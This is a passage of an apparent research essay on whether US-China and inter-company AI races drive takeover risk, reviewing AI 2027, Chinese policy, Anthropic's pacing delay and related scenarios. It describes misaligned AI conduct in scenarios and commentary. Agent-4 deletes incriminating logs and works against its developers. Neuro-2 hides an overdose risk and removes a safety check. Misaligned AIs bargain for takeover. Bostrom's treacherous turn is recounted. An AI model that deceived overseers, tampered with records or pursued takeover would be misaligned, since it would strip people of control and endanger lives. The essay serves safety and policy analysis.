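The portrayal is weakest where it shows Chinese AI development as centralized. Graylin describes Chinese developers as competing fiercely with one another to survive commercially. Zhipu (Z.AI) earns more than 60% of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own computers, while MiniMax makes about 70% of its revenue from customers abroad. ByteDance keeps its Doubao model closed and competes for Chinese consumers, and Moonshot competes with all three companies.

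Graylin argues that even publishing model weights came from this competition, not from a national strategy. Alibaba published its models to attract customers to its cloud services, DeepSeek to recruit researchers, and MiniMax to win over programmers. The Chinese government knew little about what DeepSeek had achieved until the company became famous in January 2025.

Graylin, who opposes broad export controls, has a reason to present the companies as independent. But he concedes that the state can direct them when it believes vital national interests are at stake. Examples include its control over chip purchases and its reported restrictions on DeepSeek employees' travel. Beijing could probably force a merger more easily than Washington could, since Chinese chief executives have less chance of resisting in court, but it hasn't done so publicly.

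The state's power over companies also makes a pause in China more feasible. The government already reviews models before their public release, so it has officials who can reject them. But that review would not have caught Agent-4, which OpenBrain used only internally, and a Chinese company could also use a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published a commentary titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI goes out of control?"). In it, 钟 (2026) compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

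The commentary cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, and the reply by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behavior onto machines. 钟 concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, but that the answer was to govern AI better and never to give it up. 钟 blamed America, saying that its policy follows the market and pays little attention to safety.

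China's official response sounded less sympathetic in September, when Anthropic researchers and others warned that AI might destroy humanity. According to the Straits Times column, China dismissed the warning as "fearmongering". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Straits Times news report from the same week, noted that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. They may have objected more to Americans giving the warning than to the claim that AI is dangerous.

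On November 16, *Qiushi* went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reported that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing AI development. Some Chinese readers also understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

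The looser translation changes little, because the warning about human survival doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. It is less clear whether the article signals a new policy. It appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump, who afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI. The article may therefore have prepared Party members for a deal or strengthened China's position in the talks. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. As of early December, there appears to be no public sign that Beijing has acted on the warning by limiting what companies may research.

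The article still weakens the picture of China as a rival that doesn't understand the danger. In *AI 2027*, fear of misalignment starts to shape Chinese policy in November 2027, when China offers concessions for a joint pause. A leading Party journal described the same fear a year earlier. But OpenBrain, in the scenario, also tells its critics that it takes their concerns seriously and has a team working on them. American companies have published many such warnings and kept building, and there is no reason to expect a Chinese warning to have more effect by itself.

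### The scenario's China in mid-2026

Enough time has passed to check the claims about China on which the race in *AI 2027* depends most.

| Claim for mid-2026 | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The best Chinese developer is about six months behind | Testers' estimates range from four to eight months | Right |
| China's leader commits fully to a race for AGI | AI is the technology he cares about most, but his main plan is to spread it through industry | Half right |
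| The state starts to merge AI research | The leading developers are still separate and compete with one another | Apparently wrong |
| Most new AI chips go to one giant, secure site | The largest known Chinese sites are far smaller than the largest American one | Apparently wrong |

Both apparent errors make China a stronger competitor in the story than it is in reality. Without centralization, DeepCent would have to share an already small supply of chips with its Chinese rivals, so it would run fewer experiments and probably be more than two months behind when the committee voted.

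Several companies are harder to watch than one, however. In the story, American spies could concentrate on one power plant and one developer. In reality, the next surprise like DeepSeek's could come from any of half a dozen companies, and Beijing might learn of it no sooner than Washington.

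## Whether the race narrative is self-fulfilling

American officials who accept the race narrative believe that the United States and China are competing to build superintelligence first, and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. There is little evidence that Chinese leaders currently want superintelligence for that purpose. Critics of the narrative add that acting on it could make it true.

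A bank run works this way. A sound bank can fail because its depositors believe it is about to fail and all withdraw their money at once. For the race narrative to work like a bank run, four things have to happen:

| Step | What would support it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans say that China is racing to superintelligence | Claims that go beyond what is known about China | Strong |
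| The United States acts on the claim | Policies that officials would not have chosen otherwise | Good for chip controls, mixed for regulation |
| Chinese leaders conclude that they must race too | Decisions to pursue superintelligence that follow American actions and respond to them | Good for a drive for self-reliance, weak for a race to superintelligence |
| Americans treat China's response as proof | Officials who cite that response to justify going faster | Some |

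Belief in the race narrative could turn China into a competitor for superintelligence, but it couldn't make a lead in superintelligence bring lasting dominance. If no realistic lead would do so, the two countries would be competing for an advantage neither could gain.

The argument also depends on what the two countries want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so its beliefs about the rival don't affect its choice. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each prefers not to race if the other doesn't, so two governments that each thought the other was very likely to race would start a race that neither wanted.

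### From a 2018 warning to *When the Chips Are Down*

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of the argument in 2018. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) reported that they saw risks in the narrative of an AI race as well as in an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in his 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his claim that the narrative was a fiction from the start and in important ways still is. He thought it dangerous partly because it might be self-fulfilling.

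In April 2026 he and three co-authors published *When the Chips Are Down*, which traces how the technology industry has used the race with China to promote its policies. It follows companies, investors and research groups through advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and compares what they said about China with what they wanted from Washington. One of the co-authors presented much of the material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

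Different groups had different aims. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking a larger Pentagon budget for AI, and both won large military contracts. Anthropic, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and several research institutes worried about AGI and wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the race to argue against regulation.

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

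This is good evidence of who promoted the narrative, but weaker evidence of why. Transformer accepts that some of them sincerely believed it. Its article also doesn't independently confirm the paper, because the article's author and editor both helped write the paper. On the other hand, the article criticizes some research institutes that Transformer's own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for.

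Others have since taken up the argument. In June 2026 a Cambridge project published the Bennett School of Public Policy's anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, whose contributors include the war historian Lawrence Freedman and a former Japanese foreign minister. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the contributors think the arms-race description is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

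### A rival as a reason not to regulate

The narrative can do harm inside the United States even if nobody in China hears it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* finds that industry has used the idea of an arms race to oppose regulation since the mid-2010s. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Rendall and colleagues note that he was still calling in August 2026 for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

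The clearest example for AI safety is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan. By Transformer's count, the document mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz then launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.

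Industry witnesses at Senate hearings have cited China as a reason not to regulate AI, both because it might get ahead and because it regulates too much. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzed hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which these witnesses often invoked national rivalry. One of them, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying China's regulations because a state-driven approach would harm the public.

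In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. Abiri asks whether the sacrifice would make a country safer, without disputing that there is a race. It would do so only if deregulation produced a lasting lead, regulation slowed companies down a lot, and the extra speed were worth more to national security than the lost oversight.

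Abiri rejects all three. He disputes the lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That figure may overstate how far China has caught up, because a gap in test scores can shrink when the leading models already answer nearly every question correctly, and the American lead is growing again on newer tests. Even so, a lead of several months is short, and the government would have given up oversight for much longer than that.

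His case that regulation costs little is also plausible, though much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules. A factory can often keep producing while it cuts its emissions, but an AI company that has to finish testing a model before using it may have to wait. The third condition matters most for an AI takeover. If faster development makes a company more likely to lose control of its AI, it could leave the country less secure even if the country stays ahead.

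It is hard to know how many rules the race argument has stopped, because companies would have opposed many of them anyway and often cite China just as a justification. The argument may matter more to legislators who have no stake in the industry, but they don't always accept it. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban did not become law.

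### Chip controls and chip sales

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Transformer attributes this partly to officials who expected AGI and thought that whoever built it first would gain irreversible dominance. Axios reporters later recalled that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. The chip restrictions are the best evidence that the race narrative changed American policy, because the officials had a specific theory about AGI and chose a policy that fitted it.

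Under President Trump, officials have used the same race to justify selling chips. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a broad Biden-era rule on chip exports, and in January 2026 it stopped presuming that it should refuse requests to sell H200-class chips to China, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Companies are similarly divided. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quoted Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling such sales "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology.

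If officials can use the race to defend both a ban and a sale, it probably explains how they present their policies better than which ones they choose. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. American rhetoric has been more consistent. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", and in September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" To a Chinese official, American speeches would therefore look more threatening than American export rules.

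### How China has responded

American policy has affected what Chinese developers do. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied public language-model code to build on it. Around major American policy events, this copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was largest around export controls that limited access to computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need fewer chips.

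These are correlations, and other events could have influenced Chinese developers at the same time. They are also evidence of a different response than the self-fulfilling argument predicts. Developers who share code and publish models make themselves harder to cut off. A government racing to superintelligence would more likely gather its chips and researchers in one place and keep the results secret, as China does in *AI 2027*.

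Chinese policymakers have responded similarly. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) describes their incentive to build a self-sufficient chip industry. Zhang (2026) recorded several moves by both sides in the weeks before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, including China's blocking of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, and tighter US restrictions on Chinese laboratories that test electronics. Both governments were protecting their industries, but we can infer little about superintelligence from either of these moves.

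China also had reasons to compete before Americans began talking about a race. Its five-year plans made technological self-reliance a priority before the 2022 chip controls. American fears of losing an AI race first emerged in 2017, in response to a Chinese State Council plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans added the idea that China wanted superintelligence and the dominance that would follow.

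The race narrative does seem to have been partly self-fulfilling in the case of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export controls, and they see the company's efficient models as an example of innovation under those constraints. Sacks cited R1 as proof that the race was close and that Trump was right to revoke Biden's order on AI. So an American official justified removing American rules by pointing to a Chinese success that came partly from adapting to American restrictions.

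The race narrative's effect on Chinese safety advocates may matter more for the risk of an AI takeover than its effect on chips. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, and the Party's journal *Qiushi* still published its warning about human survival the following year. But the remark illustrates how American talk of a race could make a Chinese developer less careful without making the Chinese government more ambitious.

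The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which supports racing, argues instead that China knows it is behind, so its best strategy is to slow everyone else down while it speeds up. On that view, Americans who call the race a fiction are helping China. This may be right about China's interests, since a trailing country does gain if the leader slows down, but it doesn't show that American safety rules would slow the US much or that China would use the time to pursue superintelligence.

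### What Vance took from *AI 2027*

Some critics think that *AI 2027* spreads the race narrative even though it is meant as a warning about AI. Much of its drama comes from spies, cyberattacks and the Chinese company DeepCent's pursuit of its American rival, OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain aligns its AI and DeepCent fails to, which makes AI safety and beating China look like the same goal.

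The critics' main evidence is an interview that Vice President JD Vance gave to Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in Rome in May 2025 (Catholic World Report, 2025). In the passage that Faster, Please! reproduced, Vance worried that AI might soon end cybersecurity and said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Daniel Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*. Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and he himself brought up the arms race. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China didn't.

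Vance neither committed to a pause nor ruled one out. He questioned whether China would pause too, as an official in a trust dilemma would. Supporters of the scenario count it as a success that a Vice President would even consider the idea. Critics reply that politicians who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China.

Vance probably didn't get his fear of China from *AI 2027*. In February 2025, two months before its publication, he told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and warned about authoritarian governments' use of AI. He doesn't seem to have adopted the scenario's timeline either. He told Douthat in the same interview that he expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy, as thezvi noted in *AI #117*. The scenario may have reinforced his existing views on China, but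 one interview isn't enough evidence to establish that.

The AI Futures Project anticipated the charge in a note in *AI 2027*, which acknowledges that people sometimes present a recommendation as a prediction in the hope of making it come true. The writers deny doing this and add, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". They generally favor slowing down over racing, although they don't endorse everything that follows in the slowdown ending.

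That is a good answer to the charge that AI 2027 promotes a race, but readers may still take away a different lesson from the one its writers intended. The race ending gives readers little reason to side with America, because OpenBrain, an American company, builds the AI that kills almost everyone. The criticism is fairer of the slowdown ending, in which the United States benefits from getting ahead as well as from being careful.

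The team's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is harder to read that way. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview about the scenario. Axios reported that the proposal would also spread power across more companies and countries.

### False narratives and harmful ones

Whether the race narrative is false and whether it is harmful are separate questions, though critics often say it is both. The claim of a missile gap was false, and it helped to justify an American build-up. A true claim can also be dangerous to repeat. If China did start a secret superintelligence project, American officials would need to know, but the news might lead them to skip the safety tests that could reveal a misaligned AI of their own.

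A self-fulfilling narrative is false at first but becomes true. Some Chinese developers now say openly that they want AGI. Americans who always believed in the race can take this as vindication, while critics can take it as the result they predicted. Deciding between them requires knowing whether the developers changed their minds and, if so, why. They might have imitated American ambitions, feared American dominance, or watched AI models improve and concluded that AGI was possible. Only fear of American dominance would clearly support the self-fulfilling argument.

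The United States and China would still compete over chips, Taiwan and military power if every forecaster stopped writing about China, and officials might then plan for the competition with less outside scrutiny. Precise claims would help more than silence. Evidence can support the claim that a Chinese company may build AGI within a year of an American one, which gives both governments a reason to worry about safety. It is much harder to support "China will use superintelligence to enslave us", and that claim gives Americans a reason to ignore warnings about their own AI.

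Critics who rely entirely on the claim that the race is a fiction also take a risk, because their argument would fail if Beijing announced a superintelligence project. Such an announcement would not reduce the danger of carrying on with a misaligned AI because a rival is close behind, and would probably increase it.

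## Rivalry between companies as the driver

The close rival in a takeover scenario could be another American company rather than a foreign country. American AI companies compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers, and any of them might keep using a suspect model for fear of losing to the others. If that fear could fully replace fear of China in the scenario, Americans could, without China's help, remove the pressure to keep using the model.

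### A closer rival

The leading American companies are closer in capability to one another than to any Chinese developer. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that they are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic paused for three months, it could therefore fall behind its American rivals and still be ahead of every Chinese developer.

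Companies have less at stake than countries, however. A company that falls behind loses revenue and investment, whereas a government may fear for the country's survival. Few executives could seriously claim that a competitor's success would be as bad as an AI takeover. But some have expected a company to gain a decisive commercial advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". By Amodei's own account, no company had pulled that far ahead by November 2026.

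The biggest difference from the US–China race is that one government has authority over all the American companies. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

Without government involvement, the companies would struggle to stop together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called some useful kinds of coordination "legally challenging". Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so a joint promise to hold back better models could look like a cartel. Secrecy is another obstacle, because no company can see what its competitors are training or using internally.

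| | American companies | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| What the loser fears | Lost revenue, investment and staff | Foreign domination |
| Usual lead | A few months at most | Four to eight months by testers' estimates |
| Who can stop both sides | The US government | Nobody, unless both governments agree |
| What hinders an agreement | Antitrust law and secrecy | Distrust and secrecy |

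Rivalry between companies can explain why no company stops alone, but not why the government lets them all continue. A scenario without China needs another reason for the government's inaction, such as lobbying, ignorance or dependence on the companies' products.

### Three companies a month apart

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain starts 2027 only a month ahead of NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. It lets its model reason in numbers instead of words, which makes the model more capable but its thoughts unreadable. NeuroMorph quickly does the same. Elaris finds that the method makes cheating harder to catch, and sticks with readable text because it values its reputation for reliability.

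In May and June, executives argue over whether to release their newest agents. Some want more time to fix faults and would rather use the computing power for research. Others reply that the first company to market will win the customers and investors it needs to pay for more data centers, and they prevail.

A hospital network then asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers. Training had rewarded it for speed and never included a case like this.

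NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. Congress makes the companies hand over their model weights for government testing. But NeuroMorph can't rule out that its next model, Neuro-3, has merely learned to hide its misbehavior better. It uses the model internally anyway, because OpenBrain's lead is growing. Elaris gives up readable reasoning for the same reason, although NeuroMorph's research helps Elaris train its new model, Elara-3, without the earlier cheating.

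When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and its shareholders receive 40% of the new company. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine each other. For a week, isolated copies search each other's memories, set each other tasks and look for signs of deception. They run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developers. Agent-4 has already deleted the worst evidence from its logs, and it points out everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. The human experts can say only that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, but the President shuts it down.

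By then a stolen copy has put China ahead. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which devotes 20% of its total compute to alignment and control. Agent-4 spreads to other governments, and by December it and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, have weapons in several countries. They still estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and Elara-3 will soon surpass them.

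After Iranian drones strike an Elaris data center, the misaligned AIs offer Elara-3 a deal to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. The White House accepts, and a public arms-control treaty hides the deal from most of the world. People survive and eventually settle space, but the AIs have taken most of what humanity might have had. Daniel Kokotajlo found the upheaval and the treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he noted that similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

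### Which rival forced which decision

| Decision | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|
| NeuroMorph and later Elaris adopt unreadable reasoning | American competitors |
| Companies release agents before fixing their faults | American competitors and investors |
| NeuroMorph uses Neuro-3 despite its doubts | OpenBrain's growing lead |
| NeuroMorph and Elaris merge | OpenBrain's lead and the leaked memo |
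| Military staff join the companies' security teams | Chinese theft |
| The President shuts down Agent-4 | Evidence of misalignment, despite fear of China |
| OpenBrain's computing power goes to Elaris | China's new lead |

Until September, American competitors are behind nearly every decision that makes the AIs less safe. China mostly affects what the government does.

But OpenBrain, which builds the most dangerous model, might have behaved the same way without close competitors. The scenario assumes that domestic rivals add little pressure, because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*, where it has no close American competitor. On that assumption, the domestic race does not cause Agent-4's misalignment.

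Competition even helps people in this story, because the rush to market causes the hospital deaths that alert the public before the most powerful models exist. Competition also leaves the President with Elara-3, which happens to be aligned, though the writer admits being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

Having more companies makes it more likely that at least one builds an aligned AI, and also that at least one builds a misaligned AI. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each have an independent 30% chance of building a misaligned AI. The chance that at least one AI is aligned is then 97%, and the chance that at least one is misaligned is 66%. Whether that is better than a single company's 30% risk depends on whether aligned AIs can stop misaligned ones. Aligned AIs have the support of most people and can make their case truthfully, but a misaligned AI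 can break laws without asking permission, and it gains an advantage wherever attack is easier than defense.

### Takeover without a villain

A race between companies might also lead to a takeover in which no AI plots anything. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes companies adopting AI software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't automate fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, until they no longer need anything from outside the group. Critch calls this network the production web.

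The web's goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the web harms consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether they still serve people or only appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies have the wrong goals, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

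Critch retells the story with different details, but the ending stays the same. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up with the companies. In one version, countries with strict rules relax them because the companies' business goes to countries with looser ones. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person comes back. Fixing or closing one company would therefore do little, and the remedy would be to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

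The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the story leaves out why the owners do so badly. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would automate just as fast and trade just as efficiently, then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, including food and air. If disaster were approaching, an aligned AI chief executive would explain the situation to the board and help it find a way out.

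Christiano also thought that caring about people would cost a company very little. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income while everyone else saved 99% would lose only about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is nearer a third.)

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A board might at first meet often with its AI chief executive to correct its course, then drop the meetings because they slowed the company. Every board would wish the others would stop doing this, but competition would keep any one of them from stopping alone. Christiano said that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board wants is plainly misaligned. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, added that governments with honest AI advisers would learn of the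 danger and had the power to stop it.

Christiano and Shulman make a strong case that competition alone would not defeat owners whose AIs were reliably on their side. Shulman accepted that competition still plays a smaller but dangerous part, as the main reason people would give poorly aligned AIs enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Companies can't yet count on their AIs to be reliable. After the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

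### Safety promises under competition

Some companies' safety rules allow them to adjust their requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company do this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Anthropic included a similar exception in its policy that year, reasoning that its own models would add little to a danger someone else had already created. Each exception is defensible by itself, but together they mean that one careless company could lead the others to lower their standards.

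The companies also release models in quick succession. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within 24 days of one another. The timing shows how close the competition is, but it is not evidence that any company skipped a safety test to keep up.

Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left. He warned that even a company that wanted to be responsible would face competitors who cut corners to catch up, pushing everyone to go faster. After Anthropic temporarily slowed some of its work in 2026, Adler told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just occasional slowdowns.

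By then many people inside the companies agreed. In July, employees of rival companies signed an open letter asking for the means to slow AI development deliberately. Amodei and OpenAI's head of safety signed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced his company to pause training. Parekh wrote that in September, within a day of Amodei's call to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed it, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

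A company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown that nobody enforces, and the companies have resisted letting the government slow them down. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the June order on advanced AI originally gave the government up to 90 days of access to new models before release. Technology companies pushed for 14 days, and the final figure was 30.

Competition can also improve safety, in what Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in those practices. This could spread practices that help with recruitment, but it is less likely to spread a long pause, which would slow the research that many recruits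 want to do.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic did slow down alone in November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

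The AI Futures Project modeled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low, but that the true effect is still far less than six weeks because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the new model will benefit from those improvements when its training starts. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given during those six weeks. If that model would have made research 6% faster, for example, six weeks without it would set the company back by about two and a half days.

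Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If the company kept this up, the shorter wait would have a larger effect because it would apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous model during each wait, and that it is only slightly worse.

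These figures don't measure everything the delay was for, since six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. But Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a fair complaint about the speed of development. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After reading the details, he changed the reduced speed in his comparison from 50 to 85 km/h.

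The delay is an exception to the claim that competition never lets a company slow down, but it is a weak test of that claim, because a pause that hardly postpones dangerous capabilities also hardly sets a company back in research. Anthropic may lose some sales if its next product is late, but investors didn't seem worried. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already pointed out that Amodei's worries were not enough to make him delay the company's stock market listing. A harder test would be a pause of several months in all research on more capable models while OpenAI continued.

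### What domestic law could do

The closest competition to build AGI is among American companies. A company deciding whether to release a model next month has more reason to watch its American competitors than any Chinese one, and Häggström describes Anthropic's race as mainly against OpenAI. Some critics of the race with China argue that the race among American companies is the only real one, but this is an overstatement, because several Chinese developers are less than a year behind and also say they want AGI.

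To the extent that the critics are right, the remedy is domestic regulation, which is much simpler than a treaty. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. One law could cover every company, and antitrust law would no longer stand in the way. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be best to start with such rules, although the group's *AI 2040* scenario puts international agreement first.

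The law would have to cover models that companies use only internally, because OpenBrain never released Agent-4. It would also need penalties, because a company under pressure can leave a voluntary framework, such as the one the White House and leading companies agreed on in August 2026 for the government to review new models (Nolan, 2026). Karpf makes a similar point about the outside evaluators Anthropic has let in, whom Amodei compares to bank supervisors. Supervisors can change what a bank does because the government can punish it.

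Competition with China limits how long an American slowdown could last. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, but he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and would probably require an agreement with China. American law could end the race between the companies and give researchers several months to investigate a model like Agent-4. That might be enough to show that the model is lying but, if Lifland is right, probably not to learn how to build a superintelligence that people can trust.

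## Takeover scenarios that need no race

A company with no rivals could still build an AI that takes over. It couldn't justify continuing by pointing to a less careful competitor close behind, so the scenario needs another reason why nobody stops. There may be no warning signs, or the developers may believe they have fixed the fault. People may have handed over so much work to the AI that they can't take it back, or those in charge may be unwilling to wait for the benefits they expect from it. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano told his audience that they could remove almost every aggravating factor he listed and still "be left with some risk".

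### An AI that gives no warning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the best-known story of this kind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, AI gradually comes to run trains, cars and military drones. It causes some fatal accidents, but fewer as it improves, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general AI in isolation. It behaves better the smarter it gets, so they release it, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough to get away with it.

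Bostrom gives five reasons why nobody would listen to the last critic: earlier alarms were false, the safety record is excellent, large industries depend on AI, researchers are too excited and invested to give up, and the final tests go well. He mentions national competition only in passing, as one reason the industries matter, and the researchers would still release the AI without that competition.

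An AI could start plotting only after years of good behavior. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money, until it becomes clever enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Early tests would have found no hidden plan because the AI had not yet formed one.

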